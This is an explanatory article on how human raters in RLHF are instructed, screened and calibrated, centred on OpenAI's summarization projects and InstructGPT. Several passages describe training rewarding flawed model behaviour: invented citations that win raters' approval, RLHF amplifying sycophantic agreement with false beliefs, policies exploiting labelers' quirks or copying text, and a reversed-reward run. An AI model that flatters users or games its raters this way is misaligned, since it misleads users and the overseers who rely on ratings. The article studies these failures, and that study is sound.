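# How raters are instructed and trained when language models learn from human feedback

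## How raters' judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of model answers. The developer, the organization that trains the model, pays raters to read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Research papers also call raters labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors. The developer uses their choices, often tens of thousands of them, to steer the model toward the sort of answer the raters picked.

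RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three kinds of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant: fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems where software can verify the result. Preference tuning deals largely with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. These qualities have no answer key, so training relies on raters' choices instead. The trained model therefore depends in part on who the raters are, what the developer told them to look for, and how weeks or months of reading model text affect their judgment.

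### From a choice to a reward

Training on human feedback starts with preference comparisons, in which a rater marks one of two answers as better. Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the model writes two answers with the same sensible advice. One also links to a page by a carpet makers' association, but no such page exists. The rater marks that answer as better because the link makes it look better supported.

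People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. That probability is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

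Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, and the correction is largest where the model was most wrong about the rater's choice. That choice is the only fact about the two answers in the formula, which has no separate measure of truth or quality.

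Developers can collect many comparisons at once by having raters rank several answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The researchers also tested whether a reward model merely memorizes the tastes of particular people. Reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in their training group and 69.6% of the choices of raters outside it. Most of what the reward model had learned was therefore common to the raters, which reduces the concern about individual quirks, but the raters could still share blind spots.

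The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing it too hard yields answers that score well without being good. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the rated pairs, a method known as direct preference optimization, but the policy still picks up the raters' habits.

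### Why a missed fault earns a reward

An invented link is a model tell, a recurring feature of model text that a reader can learn to recognize. If raters have not learned to recognize it and never click the link, their choices contain no penalty for invented links, so the reward model can't learn one. The link also makes the answer look researched, so raters pick such answers more often than the advice alone would justify. The reward model then attaches a positive value to text that looks like a source, and the policy moves toward producing more of it. Training rewards a fault in this way when raters miss it and it makes the answer more appealing. A missed fault that adds no appeal goes unpunished, but there is no particular pressure toward more of it.

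*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training increases one such fault, agreement with a user's false belief. Under light optimization, agreement increases if, among the answers the starting model would write, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Under heavy optimization, the average no longer determines the result, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase agreement. Training has little agreement to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

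They then tested the condition on public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Picking the top-scoring answer from more and more candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The experiment supports the predicted direction, but the derivation assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, so it does not give the size of the effect in a commercial system.

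A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which a fifth of all judgments come from people whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points toward some pattern. The pooled preference moves from 50% to 53%, and the gap between the two rewards moves by about 0.12. Optimization then multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with raters under psychological strain, and they offer a hypothesis without measurements from a real pipeline, but the arithmetic applies to any shift that many raters share, whatever its cause.

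Measurements of stylistic bias support the same conclusion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several well-known reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it just 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and compared the reward models' choices with newly collected human majority choices. The two mostly agreed on formatting, so people do seem to prefer lists, but the reward models contradicted the human majority on jargon more than half the time. A slight lean in the training choices may be enough for a reward model to treat a surface feature as a mark of quality, although this correlation cannot prove that the lean was the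 cause.

### What the developer wants from a rater

Developers shape raters' choices in three main ways before those choices reach a reward model. They write guidelines on what to prefer and how to settle conflicts between criteria, for instance when the more helpful answer is also the riskier one. They screen candidates with tests that each must pass before rating for pay or for training data. Some also hold calibration rounds, in which raters judge the same items and then see how and why researchers or other raters judged them differently.

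What guidelines, screening and calibration should achieve depends on why the developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In one, which Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. Guidelines then convey the designers' preferences, screening finds people who already share them, and calibration corrects the remaining differences. If a rater and a designer still disagree, the designer can overrule the rater. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category.

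Raters can also supply evidence about something the designers do not know. For factual questions, such as the dose of a medication, developers should screen raters for expertise and use the guidelines to ask them to draw on it. To learn what a community finds offensive, developers need a representative pool of raters, or people who understand the community's views well. Disagreement among these raters is part of the finding, and Coyne advises against discarding people over it. Coyne's main example of raters supplying evidence is Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, whose collectors let raters interpret both words for themselves.

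Finally, raters might have authority of their own, as a "mini-legislature" that represents the public and settles questions on which reasonable people disagree. Screening them for agreement with the designers or calibrating them with worked examples would undermine that authority, because it depends on their independence.

The rater's role also determines what counts as a mistake. A rater who extends the designers' judgment makes a mistake by choosing what the designers would reject, and a rater who supplies evidence makes one by getting the facts wrong. Raters with authority can hardly make mistakes unless they are unreasonable. Coyne complains that most guidelines don't specify the role, so one rater gives a personal opinion while another guesses at company policy. Coyne suspects that this causes some of the disagreement in published data.

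The ambiguity matters less for faults like the invented link. Coyne allows that designers may simply want raters to track the truth. In that case, the extension and evidence roles both require a rater who notices that the page does not exist.

### The agreement rate

The statistic developers most often publish about their raters is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. It tends to look low. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data, and cite 73% for researchers on an earlier OpenAI project.

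Two raters who agree on only 72% of comparisons may still each be right about 83% of the time. This holds if every comparison has a right answer, each rater finds it with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. They then agree when both are right, with probability p², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². Setting p² + (1 − p)² equal to 0.72 gives p of about 0.83.

Two raters who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so their judgments are useful only if they agree more often than that. When a label is rare, chance agreement is much higher. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for appeals to popularity in 50 news articles and agreed on 45 (90%). One had marked three articles and the other four, and random marking at those rates would already produce 87% agreement. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement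 is perfect, was only 0.23. Raters who flag fabrications can also show high agreement mostly by chance if fabrications are rare in the batch.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that raters' errors are independent, which fails when the same persuasive fault misleads both raters. Suppose that in a fifth of all comparisons, a sound answer competes with a more impressive one that cites a nonexistent source. Neither rater checks sources, so both always choose the impressive answer. On the other four fifths, each is still right 83% of the time, independently. Their overall agreement rises from 72% to 78% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72), while each rater's accuracy falls from 83% to 67% (0.8 × 0.83). Applying the formula to the 78% agreement would give an estimated accuracy of 87%.

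Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, distinguishes reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is correctness by some desired standard. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that a machine learning system can tolerate a good deal of disagreement if it resembles random noise, but learns patterned errors just as it learns real patterns. A developer might therefore do better with raters who disagree at random than with raters who all agree but make the same mistakes.

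An error that annotators share can be found only by comparing their labels with an outside standard. In *Play Favorites* (2025), trained annotators rated model answers in groups of three, and annotators with more expertise separately labeled a random 210 of the items. The trained annotators matched the experts' labels 91% of the time on average, while all three members of a group agreed on 81% of items. Only the 91% figure bears on correctness, and it is only as reliable as the experts' labels. If neither the experts nor the annotators click on links, for example, the comparison will miss the resulting errors.

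### Discernment and strictness

Raters can also change with tenure, the length of time or number of items over which one person works on a project. Over that time, a rater can learn to recognize model tells. The rater can also develop habituation, a weakening response to a feature after repeated exposure, and stop noticing faults they once noticed. Rater drift is the broader term for a gradual change in a rater's standards, in either direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it.

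Measuring agreement between raters can miss drift if they all drift in the same direction. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes also measuring how well each rater agrees with their own earlier labels. If raters agree with one another but not with their own earlier labels, that is a warning sign of systematic error.

Besides knowing that a rater has changed, we need to know whether the change is in discernment, the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, or in strictness, how good an answer must look before the rater approves it. Differences in strictness are common among people who label text. In *BAIT*, one of the two annotators found negativity bias in 24 of the 50 articles and the other in 11. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that exact agreement fell from 62% to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer marked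 stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators. The newcomer may have been oversensitive, or the returning pair may have grown lenient together, and the marking rates alone are not enough to tell which.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two quantities. Give a rater single answers to approve or reject, some good and some bad by a trustworthy outside standard. Let H be the share of good answers that the rater approves and F the share of bad answers that the rater approves. The formulas, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

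d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Good and bad answers each give the rater a spread of impressions, and d′ measures how far apart the two spreads lie. That is discernment. The criterion c measures where the rater draws the line between approval and rejection. A positive c means a strict rater and a negative c a lenient one.

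The four raters in this table are invented. The last column, calculated from d′ under the same theory, gives the share of correct choices each rater would make when shown a good and a bad answer side by side, as in a preference comparison.

| Invented rater | Good answers approved (H) | Bad answers approved (F) | d′ | c | Correct choices side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 78% |
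| Has learned | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 88% |
| Has habituated | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 | 69% |
| Merely stricter | 65% | 24% | 1.09 | +0.16 | 78% |

The rater who has learned approves good answers as often as the newcomer does, but approves half as many bad ones. The habituated rater approves more than half of the bad answers. The rater who has only become stricter approves 24% of bad answers, compared with the newcomer's 40%, but also rejects many more good ones, and d′ has stayed at about 1.1. A test made up entirely of bad answers would hardly distinguish this rater from the one who has learned.

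In a side-by-side choice, a rater who becomes equally harsher toward both answers still picks the same one, so a change in c (the rater's threshold) alone has little effect on pairwise data. It does more harm when raters give absolute scores or flag individual answers as unsafe or false. A change in d′ (the rater's ability to tell good answers from bad ones) affects every format.

People can get better at telling AI-generated content from real content without becoming stricter. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that could have simply taught them to call everything fake. But a comparison of hits and false alarms before and after training showed that discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the shift in strictness (c) was small and not statistically significant,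 so the gain came mainly from better discrimination. Because the analysts were deliberately taught and worked with images, the study is weak evidence about what happens to a rater who just keeps reading text.

Two cautions apply to measuring this in raters. The simple formulas hold when good and bad answers produce equally wide spreads of impressions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the correction for unequal spreads, which requires confidence ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts. Without that correction, a change in strictness can be mistaken for a change in discernment. People also differ from the start. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that individual annotators differed persistently in how strictly they judged other people's labels, so a comparison of veterans with newcomers may partly reflect who stays in the job. Following the same raters over time is safer.

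Laboratory studies in which model answers mislead people mostly use participants similar to the newcomer in the table. How far their results apply to real training depends on whether weeks or months of paid rating raise a rater's sensitivity (d′), lower it, or only shift the rater's criterion (c).

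## OpenAI's summarization projects: from outsourced labels to trained raters

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI published three papers on training language models to write summaries that people prefer. For the 2019 paper, researchers sent short instructions to an outside company and got raters' choices back. In 2020 they taught and supervised the raters themselves, and many of the same raters worked on the 2021 project. Summarization suits human raters because they can check every claim in a summary against the source text.

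### Short instructions and an outside company

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They called the Reddit task TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), the label Reddit users put on summaries of their own posts. Raters read a post and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions, a few lines long, said that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and that a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers added about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves.

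Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data, recruited the raters and handled quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted raters, had them judge many items, and used the items on which several of them agreed as benchmark questions. It then mixed these questions into freelancers' work and removed the freelancers who did badly on them. In this process, the researchers used their own labels only for occasional spot checks. All the benchmark questions used text from the model before training, so as training changed the model's output, freelancers could in principle tell the test questions from the real work.

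The researchers measured agreement after the fact, on summaries from the untrained model. An author of the paper and a rater chose the same TL;DR summary 38±5% of the time, when random picks from four options would match 25% of the time. Two authors matched 61±5% of the time and two raters 46±2%. (The main text of the paper gives 46% as the author–rater figure, but the table in its appendix assigns that number to pairs of raters.)

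The raters agreed with one another on 46% of items and with the authors on 38%, and carelessness alone would not produce that pattern. Suppose a rater judges as an author would on a share s of items and picks at random on the rest. Authors agreed with one another on 61% of items, and random picks would agree on 25%, so the rater would agree with an author on 25% + s × (61% − 25%) of items. Setting this to 38% gives s of about 0.36. Two such raters would agree on 25% + s² × (61% − 25%) of items, or about 30%, well below 46%. The raters seem to have shared a standard of their own, although the sample was small. On another task in the same paper, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, the same calculation predicts 35% agreement between raters and the measured rate was 38%, so the separate standard showed up mainly in summarization.

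### How the policy learned to copy

After training on 60,000 comparisons, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. However, they preferred the text's first three sentences to the policy's summaries on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

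Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. The second is that the untrained model already copied some of the time, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the habit. They checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with only 8 from a model fine-tuned on human summaries, which often mixed up names or merged unrelated sentences.

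Accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people, so the authors also suspect that raters took a shortcut. Raters can quickly see whether a summary repeats the source, so they could work faster by checking mainly for that. This could explain the raters' separate standard, but so could any other habit they shared.

The researchers missed the problem partly because they collected labels "online", with raters judging the latest version of the policy while it trained. Scale had to return choices quickly, and by the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Communication from raters to researchers was also weak. In one overnight run on the story task, a bug reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only the sexually explicit text that raters had been instructed to reject. The raters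 had no way to stop the run, and the researchers were asleep. The researchers suggest giving raters a way to stop training in future.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trace the low-quality summaries of 2019 to this mismatch between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded. They changed the process by collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training and working closely with the raters.

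OpenAI's later results suggest that the preference for copied text was partly justified, at least on news. The trained raters of 2020 also scored the first three sentences of an article above the human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases with a large gap and found that 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 added information not in the article. On Reddit posts, the raters of 2019 had preferred the first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but the raters of 2020 gave copied extracts poor scores. Part of this reversal may come from the data, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many of the weaker human summaries.

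The 2020 policy copied no more than a model fine-tuned on human summaries, but better raters don't fully explain this. Its training started from such a fine-tuned model. When Ziegler and colleagues had also started from one, whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts fell to 6%, though their raters still preferred the model that copied heavily to this version 80% of the time.

### Teaching the raters

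Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They found these raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these, the rater immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with them. The training therefore both calibrated raters and screened them. Because the paper does not report how many people failed or how much each improved, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining raters' agreement with the researchers came from training and how much from selection. The researchers paid by the hour rather than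 by the comparison, which weakened the incentive to take shortcuts, although raters still had to meet the speed requirement.

On the job, a rater first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". This step exposes ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story would resolve without noticing. In one example from the paper, a woman forgets to give her boss her schedule and gets no shifts that week, but a model's summary has her "scheduled for the wrong week". A rater who wrote that she must work the wrong week would notice the contradiction on reading the post. The researchers found the step helpful but report no test of it.

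The rater then read the post and marked on a 9-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Most comparisons went to one person, but 10–20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also occasionally labeled items themselves to measure each rater's agreement with them. Raters could ask questions and argue over hard cases in a shared chat room, attend office hours, and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept good raters throughout the project and dismissed the weakest. OpenAI's announcement, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, lists this monitoring and feedback among the ways the project went beyond earlier ones.

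The finished dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The paper thanks 36 raters by name, so if they did nearly all the work, they averaged about 1,800 comparisons each. Raters preferred the summaries of a small policy trained on this data to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from human summaries. An open replication, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), found that summary quality rises with model size under this kind of training. But the raters who trained the 2020 policy also graded it, a practice that Ziegler and colleagues had called "perilous", because a policy can learn to exploit its labelers' quirks.

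### What the instructions leave to practice

The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches the post's style. The published excerpt gives no rule for weighing one quality against another, which it describes as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Raters also got a labeled example, sample naive interpretations and a glossary of Reddit slang.

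Accuracy comes third in this list. The separate instructions for scoring single summaries from 1 to 7 are stricter, and a summary that adds anything to the post, however small, can score no more than 5 for accuracy. In a comparison, the rater has to decide how much such an error matters. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a post by a bride who fears that trying on wedding dresses without her mother will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary covers most of her worries but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

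Much of the standard these raters applied was therefore never in the guidelines. They learned it through practice and from feedback on their choices, which probably pointed out some faults they had missed. Someone given only the written instructions would be much less prepared than they were.

### How well the raters matched the researchers

When comparing two summaries from the same supervised model (a language model fine-tuned on human summaries), raters agreed with researchers 77±2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73±4% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries and chance agreement was 50%. The table rescales both sets of figures so that chance agreement is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%.

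| Who is compared | 2019, four options | Rescaled | 2020, two options | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Researcher and rater | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two raters | 46% | 28% | 69% | 37% |

Researchers agreed with each other about as much in both projects, so the task had probably not become much easier. But the raters, who had agreed poorly with the researchers in the first project, agreed with them in the second about as much as the researchers agreed with each other. Raters also no longer agreed with one another more than with the researchers, so the separate standard they had shared in 2019 seems to have disappeared.

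Two raters agreed on only 60±6% of comparisons between summaries by the larger reinforcement-trained policy, compared with 71±3% for a supervised model of the same size. Researchers also found such pairs hard and agreed on only about 65% of the most difficult ones. Agreement may be lower because two summaries by a good policy differ less, but any new faults of the policy would appear in these comparisons.

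Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, note that even experts are unlikely to agree perfectly on summaries. When OpenAI's researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of their disagreements were presumably due to one of them missing something rather than to differences in taste, although people also give way in discussion. Raters could also discuss comparisons in the chat room and on calls.

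### What a vote of three raters shows

Over the whole training set, two raters agreed 72% of the time. On items with enough labels, the most common choice among three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

If errors were independent, we would expect almost exactly this gain. By the agreement formula in the previous section, people who agree 72% of the time are each right with probability p ≈ 0.83. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%. A researcher who is right 83% of the time would then agree with the majority on about 78% of items (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

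The close match is evidence against large errors that raters shared with one another but not with the researchers, because voting cannot remove those, but it cannot rule out errors that everyone shared. Suppose researchers and raters all make the same wrong choice on a fifth of comparisons. To keep overall agreement at 72%, they must agree on 65% of the remaining comparisons, which means each person is right on about 77% of those. The majority vote would then match the researchers on 76% of all comparisons, as close to the measured 77% as the other prediction, but it would be right only 70% of the time, not 92%. Training raters to choose as researchers do can create such errors by passing on the researchers' blind spots.

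Stiennon and colleagues also tried cleaning the data. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. One would expect this if most bad labels were random noise rather than a consistent error. The researchers had already dismissed the weakest raters, so the result does not mean that careful selection was pointless. They also measured the reward model by how well it predicted raters' more confident choices, so a fault that all the raters missed would not have lowered its score.

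### The check for drift

In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues had already seen raters' 1-to-10 scores for summaries drift as the raters adjusted to the policy's changing output. Changes in strictness affect side-by-side choices less, but raters can also change what they look for, and Stiennon and colleagues set up a check for that.

The researchers included anchor comparisons in most batches, each pairing a summary from the supervised model with the poster's own. A change in how often raters preferred one or the other would probably have meant that their criteria had shifted. The researchers report that the preference "stayed relatively constant, within noise".

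This is some evidence against a large change in how raters responded to model text. Raters who had grown used to its common faults should have chosen the model's summary more often, and raters who had learned to spot them should have chosen it less often. But the paper publishes no figures over time, and a small shift would be hard to detect. For one of the supervised models, the dataset contains only 438 such comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. A shift of less than 5 points could easily be mistaken for noise. Even a shift that small could matter, because training can amplify a slight bias in raters' choices.

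The anchor also changed during the project, because the researchers replaced the supervised model several times. The first version was smaller than the later ones. If the later versions wrote better summaries, raters could have become more critical of model text even though their preference stayed constant.

The biggest gap in the anchor comparison, which set supervised-model summaries against human ones, is that it included none from the reinforcement-trained policy. By the paper's breakdown of the dataset, about 12,100 of the last 17,600 comparisons that raters made included at least one of that policy's summaries. Reinforcement learning can give a policy telltale phrases that the supervised model never or rarely uses. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues noticed in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that their reinforcement-trained model had come to favor summaries that began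 with "[X] reflects". Stiennon and colleagues found a possible source of another such phrase in their smaller reward model. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, it scored a human summary higher 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. If raters learned to dislike such phrases, or stopped noticing them, their preference between supervised-model and human summaries could stay the same.

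Another test in the 2020 paper could have served as a better check. Raters made small improvements to existing summaries, and other raters compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. They preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76% when it was shorter, which suggests that they recognized improvements more readily when those added text. Repeating the test every few months with the same raters, on summaries by the current policy, would have shown whether they were getting better or worse at recognizing improvements. The researchers report only one set of results.

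### The book project of 2021

Wu and colleagues trained models to summarize whole novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. Half of the 36 raters thanked in the 2020 paper are thanked again in this one, but the paper does not compare them with the newcomers. The main addition to the 2020 procedure was peer review, in which a second rater often gave detailed feedback on finished work and the first rater could reply. The guidelines asked raters to treat each summary's length as a budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better, and the researchers found that length no longer had a significant effect on ratings. Judging became harder at the higher levels, where raters compared summaries of text that a model had written, and they agreed less when that text was less coherent.

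## InstructGPT: screening tests and changing instructions

Unlike the summarization tasks, most of the prompts for InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, came with no source text for checking the answers. Customers trying out OpenAI's models wrote most of the prompts. Raters classified about 46% of these customer prompts as requests for open-ended writing, 12% as questions without a supplied text, 11% as requests for ideas and only 4% as requests for a summary. The raters' choices also affected paying customers because, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the InstructGPT models became the default on its API, the service through which outside developers use its models.

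Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI. They kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with raters who worked full-time. The raters wrote example answers for the first stage of training, ranked model answers to train the reward model, and later judged the finished models. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, nearly three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest groups came from the Philippines, Bangladesh and the United States.

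### Four tests for candidates

Some prompts touched on controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted raters who would recognize sensitive content. They defined this as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because it was toxic, sexual, violent or political. They assessed candidates in four ways.

| What the candidate did | How the researchers judged it | Soft cutoff |
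|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive prompts and answers in a test set | Agreement with the researchers' own flags | 75% |
| Ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average grade on a 7-point scale | 6 out of 7 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | Subjective judgment | None |

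The fourth criterion was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not legally do. The researchers asked candidates what they knew about different groups and tried to assemble a team whose combined knowledge covered many of them. They worked from anonymized data and used the cutoffs as a guide, but made the final choice by judgment.

A 75% cutoff for rankings looks demanding, since the researchers on the 2020 summarization project had agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. In practice, its difficulty depends on the length of the test. Ouyang and colleagues don't report that length, how many people applied, or how many passed. If the test had 100 separate comparisons, a candidate whose true agreement with the researchers was 72% would score 75% or more about three times in ten.

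Three of the four criteria concern sensitive content, and none requires a candidate to find a factual error. A candidate could meet all four without following a link or looking up a citation. The ranking test could reward finding errors, but only where the researchers had spotted them before making their own rankings.

The criteria also mix two of the roles Coyne distinguishes. The two agreement tests suit raters who stand in for the designers, while the question about cultural groups suits raters chosen for knowledge that the designers may not have.

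### Scoring, tagging and ranking

New raters went through onboarding. The researchers then gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues do not say what the onboarding contained, so it is unclear whether raters were calibrated as they had been on the 2020 summarization project.

For each prompt, a rater first scored the answers one at a time, giving each an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it. These questions covered whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or contained a hallucination, meaning made-up information. They also covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice, insults to protected groups, and whether the answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. The rater then ranked all four to nine answers from best to worst.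 The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings and dropped ties. If a rater noticed an invented fact and tagged the answer as a hallucination but still ranked it first, the tag would not affect the reward model. The tags served mainly to compare finished models. The published hallucination rates cover only "closed-domain" tasks, in which the answer should use only the text that the user supplied, so they would not count an invented web link in an answer about carpet stains. In closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from.

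Raters were also instructed to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and generally to skip those that required expertise they lacked. This presumably kept some uninformed choices out of the data, but it relied on raters recognizing when they didn't know enough to judge, which can be harder when an answer is fluent.

### The guidelines for the final evaluations

The paper's appendix contains a page-long excerpt from the guidelines, which asks raters to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless.

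A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve the task. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it poorly, and doesn't ramble. It also shouldn't assume the reader is American, so "football" need not mean American football. The rater had to guess the intention from the prompt alone, and the researchers acknowledge that the guess could differ from what the user wanted.

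Truthful answers contain accurate information and do not mislead. A summary should add no details of its own, and an answer should reject any false premise in the question. In the guidelines' example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and "It's not totally clear" would be a bad reply.

Harmless answers cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. The examples of harm include abusive language, unrequested sexual or violent content, bad real-world advice and promotion of illegal activity.

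For most tasks, according to the excerpt, truth and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. Raters should let the more helpful answer win only if it meets three conditions:

- it is much more helpful than the other answer;
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the end user. If they can't tell which one that is, they should rank the answers as tied. For borderline cases, the guidelines suggest asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task.

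In an invented example, a tenant asks for help because the landlord is keeping the deposit. Answer A is a firm, well-written letter that is ready to send, but it cites a section of tenancy law that does not exist. Answer B contains no letter, but it correctly explains that the rules depend on where the tenant lives and suggests asking the landlord for an itemized list of deductions. Answer A meets the first condition, because the tenant wanted a letter. It probably fails the second, because a false legal claim is more than a slight inaccuracy, and it certainly fails the third, because this is legal advice. The rater should therefore rank B higher.

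That result requires the rater to look up the citation. A rater who takes the citation at face value will find Answer A just as truthful as B and much more helpful, and will rank it first. The rule about high-stakes domains does not come into play, because however carefully it is worded, it can only settle conflicts between truth and helpfulness that raters have noticed. The customer-assistant question does not help either, since most people would rather receive the letter if they believed it.

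### Helpfulness came first during training

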